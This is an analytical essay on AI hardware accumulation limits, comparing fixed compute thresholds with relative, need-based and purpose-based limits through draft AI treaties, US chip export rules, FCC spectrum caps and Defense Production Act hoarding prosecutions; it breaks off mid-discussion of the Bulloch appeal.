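# Limiting how much AI hardware an actor may hold without a fixed compute threshold

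## What a limit on holding AI hardware is

An accumulation limit is a rule on how much AI hardware a person, company or country may hold at a time. Most proposals that specify how much is too much use a fixed compute threshold, a quantity of computing power that stays the same until someone amends it. A limit could instead depend on how much hardware the holder reasonably needs or how the holder intends to use it, as rules on other scarce or dangerous goods often do.

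### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind machine learning, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing chips. One chip is rarely enough for serious work, so developers connect many with fast links to form a cluster, which can split a single job among thousands of chips. There is no sharp line between AI chips and other processors, because the graphics processors in gaming computers do the same arithmetic more slowly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s.

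Capacity is the number of operations that a chip or cluster can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Total computation is the number of operations that a job uses from start to finish, measured in FLOP. A small cluster can perform a large total computation if it runs for long enough. One H100 running at full capacity for a day performs roughly 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

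A limit on hardware would restrict different experiments from a limit on total computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 technical advances behind two open language models and estimates the computing resources used to develop each one. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, which a single H100 could perform in half a day. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used the capacity of about 50 H100s. Almost any limit on total computation would have allowed the ZeRO experiment, but a limit of eight H100s per holder would have prevented it while still allowing the transformer to be developed.

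Chips differ in speed, so a rule also needs a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the length gives it about the same TPP in both cases. At 16 bits, its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The older A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000, so it counts as a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

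### What a rule can limit

The most direct rule limits the chips an actor may hold, whether or not they are plugged in. Barnett calls this a hardware cap and gives the example of 5,000 trillion operations a second, which would allow each actor 5 H100s or 16 A100s.

A rule can instead count only chips that are networked together, as a US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the order as requiring reports from providers hosting clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. That capacity is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same chips stored unconnected would not have met the test.

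Another kind of limit applies to the computation used in one training run, the process that produces an AI model. This rule counts total operations, regardless of who owns the hardware. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a variation, an annual cap on the computation that companies use to run finished models for consumers. It excludes training on the ground that a blanket cap would damage research.

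Renting computing power can be a way around a limit on AI hardware or a way to make the limit easier to enforce, depending on what the limit is for. A company with no chips of its own can rent computing power from a cloud provider, so a limit that counts only owned chips misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) treats restrictions on remote access as a shift in US policy, from blocking single shipments to managing how much computing power a buyer accumulates and uses over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead advises governments to restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers to the cloud, because chips in a few large data centres are easier to track.

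### Four aims

One aim is to prevent dangerous AI development. If the danger comes from what a large enough cluster can do, the limit should apply to everyone, including allies, and its size should depend on technical facts about AI. Needing more chips should not exempt anyone. A company trying to build a superhuman AI does need an enormous number of chips, so a rule based on need alone would allow the most ambitious projects to hold the most. This is probably the most serious difficulty for a need test, and it is a reason to consider purposes as well. Hardware limits are also unlikely to be enough by themselves. Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 advances he studied, though he worked from published experiments and so missed any compute the researchers used on failures.

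A limit meant to deny capacity to a rival state has to compare countries. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on China's ruling party, asked the Commerce Secretary to hold China's total computing power, including chips it makes itself, to 10% of America's. He worried about "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", in which China builds up a large stock of chips that each pass the export rules. His limit puts no ceiling on the United States, and he wants the gap to widen. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues for a fixed American advantage instead of the largest possible one, with a cap on the quantity of exports. The AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 US export rule that the government later dropped, applied similar thinking to a middle tier of countries. Its objective was to keep them at least a generation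 behind the frontier, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

A competition authority has a different concern, that large holdings can shut other firms out. The OECD warns that exclusive agreements can keep rivals from getting any computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). A limit with this aim would depend on market shares and control through contracts, and a firm might breach it with chips it only rents. This aim also conflicts with the first. If governments follow *The Closing Window* and push small buyers towards the cloud, inspection becomes easier, but the firms that already dominate the market gain customers.

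The last aim is to share out scarce supply, which matters only while buyers want more chips than factories can deliver. Existing proposals would ration chips by nationality or price. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have chip companies meet US demand before shipping to countries under arms embargoes. Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic backed it and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. In Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, countries cap their total production of computing hardware and sell permits to the highest bidder, who may not have the greatest need. A need test fits this aim best, because the harm comes from chips sitting in one company's storeroom while another company has work for them.

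### Two draft agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed hardware rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published it in November 2025. The draft first limits training runs. It prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

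A ban on large training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft also regulates hardware. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work jointly on a job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are therefore a covered cluster. The draft requires governments to move every covered cluster into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

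The limit is 16 H100s partly because of how long that many chips would take to reach the treaty's thresholds. Working with 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. An unmonitored owner could therefore enter the band that needs approval but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited one. The other reason is that few private individuals would come near the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They describe their numbers as best guesses, and would let the treaty's technical body lower this limit, perhaps to eight, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that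 a given capability takes.

Strictly speaking, the draft does not cap holdings. A company may own 100,000 chips as long as inspectors can see what it does with them. The draft also counts chips by where they are and how they are networked, rather than by owner. Someone with ten H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings would hold a hundred without having a covered cluster, although the draft forbids breaking up an existing cluster to escape the rule and tracks newly made chips separately. A gaming café with fifty top-end machines, however, has more than 16 H100-equivalents in one room, by the conversion that Baker, Kulp and colleagues use. The draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, so the café is apparently a covered cluster. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they took great care to leave hobbyists alone.

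An earlier draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets numerical thresholds for AI systems but not for hardware. Its prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers must follow safety regulations above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. For hardware, it only requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware". One online commenter objected that the treaty never defines "large concentrations" and probably has to for the reporting duty to be useful.

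The treaty's text supports the commenter. The phrase occurs twice in the article on monitoring but is not among the nine definitions at the front of the treaty. Those definitions do include "advanced hardware", which means powerful chips that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. A single H100 at its 16-bit speed performs 10²¹ operations in about twelve days. The treaty counts 32-bit operations, which would take the chip longer, but it sets no time limit. The definition therefore covers a great many chips, and only the word "large" can exempt ordinary owners.

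There is some case for vagueness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also decline to put a figure on "large-scale" computing, because a figure could mislead readers into thinking that a particular quantity is known to be significant. That reason is fair in a research paper but weaker in a treaty, where a government has to decide whether a given building goes on the list. Scher and colleagues argue that quantitative caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Still, a test need not be numerical, and Miotti and Wasil's clause has no test of any kind.

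### Limits without a fixed number

A relative limit is a share of, or ratio to, a quantity that changes, such as Moolenaar's 10% of the American total. A need test allows holdings up to what the holder reasonably needs for its activity over a stated period. A hospital, for example, could keep enough chips to read the scans it expects in the coming year. A purpose test allows holdings only for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Under a use test, a holder that leaves its chips idle can lose the right to hold them.

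Nobody appears to have published a full need-based limit on AI hardware. Six searches up to October 2026, three of a preprint archive and three of the open web, found none, though they did not cover the news and could have missed a proposal under an unfamiliar name. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, also includes no type of policy based on what a holder needs, though some of the eight specify a compute threshold.

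Purpose has had slightly more attention. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns devices built into chips to enforce rules on their use, and it raises the possibility of requiring these devices only for certain end uses or end users. Such a requirement would determine which chips must carry the device, but not how many chips anyone may hold.

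## Fixed numbers and numbers that move

A fixed threshold is easy to obey and check. A university laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each can count its chips and see that it is at, but not above, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16, and an inspector can do the same. Under a need test, both would have to consider what the laboratory is working on and whether it could manage with fewer chips.

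Legal theorists call these two approaches rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when the law's requirements are worked out. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, is mostly worked out before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of that work to a court afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because the legislator has to study the problem and choose the figure, but less to apply, because drivers don't have to guess what a court would consider excessive and courts don't have to work it out in each case. Which approach takes less work overall depends largely on how often the same question comes up. Answering it in advance saves work if thousands of people face it every day, but most of that effort is wasted if cases are rare and unlike one another.

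By this reasoning, a number suits small holders of AI hardware, and a standard may suit the largest. Many laboratories, start-ups and gaming cafés have a few dozen chips at most, and a separate inquiry into each would not be worth the expense. Few companies hold 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, so a regulator could spend months on each of them.

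A fixed number is also hard to bargain over once it is in force. A company cannot argue that 17 chips are really 16, but under a limit based on reasonable needs, it can pay experts to argue that its needs are reasonable. Much of the bargaining over a fixed number moves to the drafting stage, where companies will lobby for a higher one, but it happens in one place and the result applies to everyone.

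A limit this simple treats different uses the same way. Sixteen H100s used to read X-rays count the same as sixteen used to train a model to design viruses. Kaplow points out that a rule need not be simple, so a legislator could write separate numbers for hospitals and AI developers, but that would give companies a reason to classify themselves as hospitals.

Thresholds also give people a reason to stay just below them. The AI Diffusion Rule, the US export rule of January 2025, let exporters send a buyer outside the rival countries up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 high-end chips, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. Thirty such buyers could together receive slightly more than the quota that the rule set for a whole country. To guard against this, the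 rule required exporters to ship directly to the final buyer, without distributors, and to get the buyer to certify that it was within the limit. These requirements work only if somebody can tell when one actor is behind several buyers.

### How a threshold ages

Sixteen H100s working at half their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers perform 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years, and few people would wait that long for an illegal model. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit numbers.

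Better training methods, however, keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of performance. Barnett estimates that this number falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years the factor is 3³, or 27, so a model as good as today's 10²⁴-FLOP model needs only 3.7 × 10²² operations, which the same 16 chips can perform in 54 days. To keep the training time at four years, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 0.6 of an H100. The possible reduction to eight H100s that Scher and colleagues mention would offset less than eight months of progress at this rate.

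The rate itself is uncertain. Barnett takes his figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which means a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Over three years, that range makes a very large difference:

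| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 810 days | 450 days | 250 days |
| 3 times | 490 days | 160 days | 54 days |
| 5.3 times | 280 days | 52 days | 10 days |

The slower rates may apply to small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save more compute at larger scales, above all the transformer, and concluded that progress for small models has been far slower than earlier estimates assumed. A run on 16 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers, so the top row of the table may be the most accurate. Even in that row, the wait falls from four years to about eight months.

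A regulator could start with a stricter limit to allow for future progress, but it has to decide what the limit should prevent. One online commenter thought a limit of 16 H100s too strict, because 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the largest so far. The commenter suggested 64 H100s, which would take about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. But at a threefold gain a year, algorithms would reach that efficiency in about two years, and there is no reason for progress to stop there. After five years, 64 H100s could match that run in about two years. The drafters replied that their treaty needs a lower limit because it aims to stop runs far smaller than the largest so far.

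Falling prices cause a different problem. Barnett cites an improvement of about 1.3 times a year in computing power per dollar. If that continues, the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost around $230,000 three years later. More small firms and hobbyists will own enough hardware to reach a limit that the drafters meant to set well above their holdings. The regulator cannot raise the limit to spare these buyers while also lowering it to keep up with more efficient algorithms.

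### Whether a cap would slow the ageing

A hardware limit might stay effective for longer if it also slowed the research that makes algorithms more efficient. Barnett's study is the first attempt to measure this. For each of the 36 advances he studied, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including trial versions. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

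He then modelled hardware caps and FLOP caps. A FLOP cap limits the operations an actor may use in a given period, such as 10²¹ a month, and the budget renews each month or after an audit. For each cap, he counted the advances whose published experiments had stayed below it.

A FLOP cap at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36, including ZeRO, used a negligible number of operations. These nine are mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can test them by running only a few steps on a lot of hardware. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about US export controls, since rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

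A cap would block less than the count suggests, because researchers short of chips could run smaller experiments or run the same ones for longer. But many of the papers leave out the later, larger tests that show whether a method still works at scale, so the count could also be too low. The study covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and only open models. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, and those may have taken far more hardware.

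Barnett's trends suggest that a fixed cap would restrict research more each year. The hardware used for each new advance has grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If this continues, the median advance in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight would rule out most new research of the present kind. Meanwhile, eight chips will become able to train better models. The tighter limit on research may not offset this, because Barnett expects that scarcity could push researchers towards methods that need little computing power, and those methods make a small cluster more dangerous.

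### Quotas and shares in the AI Diffusion Rule

Legislators can deal with thresholds going out of date by writing a formula instead of a fixed number. A relative limit is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, because the formula is set in advance, but someone has to keep measuring the quantity it depends on.

The AI Diffusion Rule used both fixed and relative limits. Its official text, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites a law that requires the agency's export-control rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted". A fixed quota meets the first requirement well but the second poorly.

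The rule put countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, the bottom tier was rivals and embargoed states, including China, and the middle tier was everyone else. According to Perkins Coie, each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 H100s, which it could double by giving the United States certain assurances. The agency would presume in favour of granting licences until a country had used up its quota, and then refuse them. India and Malta had the same quota, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. Using the same quota for every country in the tier made the rule very easy to apply, but the quota bore almost no relation to what either country might need.

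Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for an authorisation that restricted where they put their chips but had no fixed limit. A company could keep at most 25% of its total AI computing power in the middle tier and at most 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

The number of chips these shares allow grows with the company's total. A company with 200,000 H100s could have put 14,000 of them in Malaysia, well below the country's quota. One with a million could have put 70,000 there, more than the basic quota. A company could therefore raise its limit abroad by building more at home, which was presumably what the agency wanted. But a limit based on each company's own total cannot stop a country from accumulating a great deal of hardware, especially when several companies build there.

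The rule also had a threshold for AI models that adjusted automatically. It controlled the export of closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. However, it exempted any model that took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally capable one. This addresses one way a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but it also means that a single developer could loosen the control for everyone by publishing a powerful model.

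The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

### Half of American shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, loosened controls on chips for China. The agency previously presumed against granting licences for these chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chips are below fixed ceilings of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is below both ceilings.

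The limit on quantity depends on shipments within the United States. For each type of chip, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may be at most half the total TPP that the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, since the chip went on sale. If the maker has shipped 100,000 units to those customers, up to 50,000 may be exported to China and Macau.

The number of chips this allows depends on American sales, which outsiders can only estimate. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and assumes that 85% went to American customers. That gives China up to 850,000, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 when a similar AMD chip is included. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations treats the two million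 as American sales alone, which gives China a million. He also counts perhaps another million H100s. The agency does not have to guess, since applicants must report their American shipments, but the public cannot easily check its calculations.

Either figure is large compared with Chinese production, which CNAS estimates would equal about 390,000 H200s in 2026. The imports could therefore more than double China's supply for the year. CNAS also explains how the United States could still move further ahead under the limit. American buyers had mostly moved on to newer chips by then, so the total used to calculate China's share had almost stopped growing, and the relative limit had in effect become a fixed one. If American computing power kept roughly tripling each year, the American lead would widen.

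McGuire calculates that extending the same formula to a newer chip, Nvidia's GB300, while American companies were buying it in bulk, could allow 2.5 million of them into China the next year. He estimates that this would increase the computing power China installed that year by over 1,000%, compared with relying on its own chips. A 50% limit can therefore add very little to China's computing power or a great deal, depending on the age of the chip. Because the limit applies to each product separately and ignores chips that China makes itself, it does not guarantee that China's total stays below half of America's.

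Besides this formula, the January rule contains a condition that is closer to a standard. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly promise this, because the head of TSMC, which makes the chips, had said that its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. McGuire argues that the rule would block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully and would achieve little if they applied it loosely. He adds that the government would find it hard to prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false certification. The 50% limit is much easier to check, which is an advantage of numerical limits, even those that move.

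However, the administration can change the rule or approve exports above its 50% limit, so CNAS describe it as a statement of current policy. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, while companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the ceiling. This may be a coincidence, and nothing published so far shows whether officials stopped because of the limit. McGuire, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, doubted that they had conducted any serious security review.

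Approvals also don't reliably show how many chips an actor holds. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, and China's own restrictions were keeping about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### The rolling technical threshold

John Moolenaar's August 2025 proposal, which includes the 10% cap described earlier, also sets a moving limit on chip quality. In his letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, he calls this a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips that are at most slightly better than the best it can make itself in commercial quantities. Each year, intelligence agencies would assess what China can make, and the export-control agency would then set ceilings on processing performance, performance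 density (performance relative to chip size), connection speed and memory bandwidth.

How fast the limit rises depends on whose technology it is tied to. Moolenaar objects to tying it to American technology, for instance by selling China America's fourth-best chip, because American chips improve quickly and China's allowance would improve with them. A limit tied to Chinese technology moves only when China itself makes progress, and it still gives Chinese companies a reason to buy American chips, which he also wants. But it depends on an estimate of a rival's secret capabilities, and the rival can influence that estimate by hiding or exaggerating what it can do.

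The 10% cap on China's total computing power needs even more measurement, and the available figures disagree on whether China is below it. Moolenaar's letter says that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million. Ten per cent of 14 million would be 1.4 million, leaving room for China to import over a million chips that year. But CNAS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, drawn from a study of AI supercomputers, that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI computing power and countries other than China had 11.5%. That leaves 14.1% for China, or about 19% of the American total.

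These figures can both be correct, since one compares a year's new chips and the other compares existing stocks. The limit seems to apply to stocks, since the letter is about the total computing power a nation possesses. If so, China already had nearly twice the limit when Moolenaar proposed it, and the agency would have had to refuse every licence. If the American total tripled in a year while China's stayed the same, China would fall below 10% after about seven months. The letter does not specify what should happen in the meantime, or what should happen if China exceeded the limit through its own production, which American licences cannot prevent.

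### Nvidia's ceiling on Chinese customers

Companies can set relative limits too. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers that they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), five people described the requirement to the Financial Times. They said it applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales teams had passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

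Nobody outside seems sure what the 49% is a share of. Stan's first article refers to services; Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, refers to revenue; and Stan's later report, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026), refers to a provider's chips. These measures can give quite different results. Suppose a provider with 10,000 chips rents 6,000 older ones to Chinese customers at $1 an hour and 4,000 newer ones to others at $3. Chinese customers then account for 60% of its chips but a third of its revenue.

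The ceiling mostly keeps providers from depending on Chinese customers. However it is measured, it does not limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in total. A provider can take on more Chinese business if it also finds more customers elsewhere, and a Chinese company can rent from ten providers, each below the 49% ceiling.

That limit did not apply in practice for long. By 26 November 2026, a week after a new US rule on remote access took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling providers that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. The sellers' limit on Chinese use was therefore zero, a fixed threshold that is unusually convenient because it is the same whether one counts chips, services or revenue.

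### Ranking and absolute capacity

A relative limit can preserve a ranking between actors. Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has one million, the most that Moolenaar's limit allows. If the American total triples each year and China buys as much as the limit permits, after three years the United States has 270 million and China has 27 million. China still has 10% of the American total, and the gap has grown from 9 million to 243 million, as Moolenaar would want.

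China would also have nearly three times as much computing power as the United States had at the start. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year as well, China's 27 million would do as much work as 729 million would have done at the start. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to win a commercial race, the ranking may matter most. If the fear is that China could use AI to develop a particular weapon, what matters is whether it has enough computing power to do so, and a lead over China gives the United States time more than protection. In this example, China would reach America's original capacity in about two years.

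A relative limit by itself is almost useless for preventing dangerous AI altogether. The leader has no ceiling, and the follower's ceiling rises whenever the leader builds more. Limiting each company's share of the world's chips has the same problem, because ten companies with a tenth each can all keep growing. Tying the follower's limit to the leader's hardware has one advantage for an agreement to slow down, which is that the follower's allowance stops growing if the leader stops building. But it doesn't oblige the leader to stop. An agreement with this aim would need an absolute limit on at least one actor, and that limit would become outdated in the ways described above unless a body with the power to lower it did so regularly.

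A relative limit suits competition policy much better, because the harm there depends on how much one firm holds compared with others. Telecommunications regulators have long experience with such limits.

### From a cap to a screen

Mobile phone companies need radio spectrum, and a company that held most of it could shut out competitors. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited each company to 45 megahertz of the spectrum for mobile phone services in any area, about a quarter of the 180 megahertz then available. It would therefore take at least four companies to use all of it.

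As demand for mobile services grew, operators complained that the cap kept them from getting the spectrum they needed. In 2001 the FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz and decided to end it from the start of 2003. Since then it has reviewed mergers and transfers of spectrum case by case, looking more closely if a deal would leave a company with more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in a local market. The threshold in megahertz has risen as the FCC has made more spectrum available, while the proportion has stayed roughly the same.

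If a deal exceeds this screen, the FCC examines the particular market, including how many competitors there are and whether they have enough spectrum to expand. Exceeding the screen does not itself make the deal illegal. In Kaplow's terms, a rule that is easy to apply disposes of most deals, and a standard that takes more work to apply decides the rest. Because the number only starts an inquiry, setting it wrong does less harm than setting a cap wrong. A company slightly above the number can explain itself, although one that stays slightly below will usually escape attention.

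The arrangement would be harder to run for AI chips. The FCC issues spectrum licences, so it knows the total and who holds what, whereas no regulator has a comparable register of chips. Spectrum also changes hands in large, occasional deals, which the FCC can review as they happen. AI companies buy chips continually, so a regulator would need to choose when to review their holdings, perhaps when it approves a new data centre or receives an annual report. It would also have to decide what to examine when a company exceeds the screen. The FCC examines competition, but if the concern is that a company is hoarding scarce chips, the regulator would have to examine how many the company reasonably needs.

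## Reasonable need in the law against hoarding

Laws against hoarding have long limited people's stocks of scarce goods without naming a quantity. During the First World War, the United States made it unlawful to keep more food than one reasonably required. A law from the Korean War covers almost any scarce material, and the government used it against mask dealers in 2020. Both laws contain a test of need that a legislator could adapt for AI chips, but American courts have addressed excessive prices much more than excessive stocks.

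### Section 102 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President wide powers over the supply of goods for national defence. Section 102, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018), covers only materials that the President has designated as scarce or as likely to run short if people accumulate them. Nobody may accumulate more of these materials than the "reasonable demands" of their business, household or personal use, or accumulate them to resell above "prevailing market prices".

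Breaking either clause is an offence. If flour were on the list, a baker with ten years' supply would break the need clause even if he never meant to sell any. A dealer who bought one pallet to sell at triple the usual price would break the resale clause, even though a pallet is not much flour for a dealer.

The need clause adjusts to each holder without amendment. A hospital can keep more masks than a dentist because it uses more. But the clause specifies no period, and whether a stock is excessive depends on how long it is meant to last. A hospital that uses 500 masks a day would use 10,000 in 20 days. A court would have to decide whether keeping enough for 200 days is reasonable.

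The President can make the rule more specific by setting conditions on stocks above reasonable demands. Congress added this power in 1951 so that the President could let companies keep large inventories of critical materials in certain cases.

Only wilful breaches are crimes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *United States v. Bulloch* (2026).

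### The medical designations of 2020

President Trump activated section 102 early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His executive order of 23 March 2020, *Preventing Hoarding of Health and Medical Resources* (Federal Register, 2020), let the Secretary of Health and Human Services decide which medical goods to designate. It also let the Secretary gather information on how supplies were distributed nationwide, and required him to withdraw any designation that was no longer necessary.

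Two days later the department (HHS) designated 15 categories of goods, including N95 respirators, ventilators, surgical gloves and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Its *Notice of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2020) describes some of these goods in technical detail but does not give a maximum quantity for any of them. The designation was due to lapse after 120 days. HHS extended it that July with its *Extension of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2020), and again a year later, with some changes, in the Federal Register's *Extension of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2021).

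Households and hospitals therefore had to judge for themselves how many masks were too many. In remarks quoted in Land Line's *Trump signs executive order to prevent hoarding*, Attorney General William Barr tried to reassure them that the government was after people who hoarded on an industrial scale to manipulate the market and make windfall profits, not consumers or businesses "stockpiling supplies for their own operations". This policy was much narrower than the statute, whose need clause also covers a business that overstocks for its own use.

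The prosecutions followed Barr's policy. Amardeep Singh, a Long Island shopkeeper, was the first person charged under the Act in the pandemic. Prosecutors alleged he had stored almost six tons of gowns, masks and hand sanitiser in a warehouse and sold them at excessive prices, according to WSHU's *Long Island Man Charged With Hoarding And Price Gouging PPE* (2020). Some defendants were new to the trade, such as Milk & Honey Ventures, which had not dealt in protective equipment before March 2020, according to the charge in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States v. Milk & Honey Ventures, LLC* (2022).

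The best-documented stockpile belonged to Krikor Topouzian. The government alleged that he bought about 79,160 N95 masks in March and April 2020 at an average of $5.08 each, according to *United States v. Topouzian* (2021), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois. It also alleged that he sold about 11,492 of them by 22 April, some for as much as $19.95, and kept selling after the FBI warned him in person about his prices.

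Prosecutors charged Topouzian and Kent Bulloch, the defendant in the New York appeal, under the resale clause alone. The Justice Department used the same wording in a charge against Kevin Lipsitz. None of the three cases tested the need clause.

The evidence probably explains the choice. Prosecutors had Topouzian's prices and, by their account, text messages in which he boasted of his profits, as evidence that he meant to sell above the market price. To show that he had too many masks, they would have had to establish how many a mask dealer reasonably needs. He sold about 460 a day over 25 days, and at that rate his purchases would have lasted nearly six months. A jury might well have found six months' stock unreasonable in an emergency, but a defence lawyer could have argued that supplies were unreliable and demand was rising.

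### Buying in bulk and selling at once

A jury convicted Bulloch, a lawyer, of conspiracy even though he never planned to keep a stockpile. In April 2020 he discussed a deal with an undercover FBI agent posing as a mask dealer. Bulloch would hold the agent's money, use it to buy a million masks at $3.80 each and ship them to the agent, who would resell them at $5.70. Bulloch would get a tenth of the profit, or $190,000. The judge gave him two years' probation and a $1,000 fine.

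He appealed over the meaning of "accumulate" in Section 102. Because the section opens with "In order to prevent hoarding", he argued that to accumulate must mean to hoard, and that hoarding means gathering goods over a period of time. He had intended to pass the masks on as soon as he got them.

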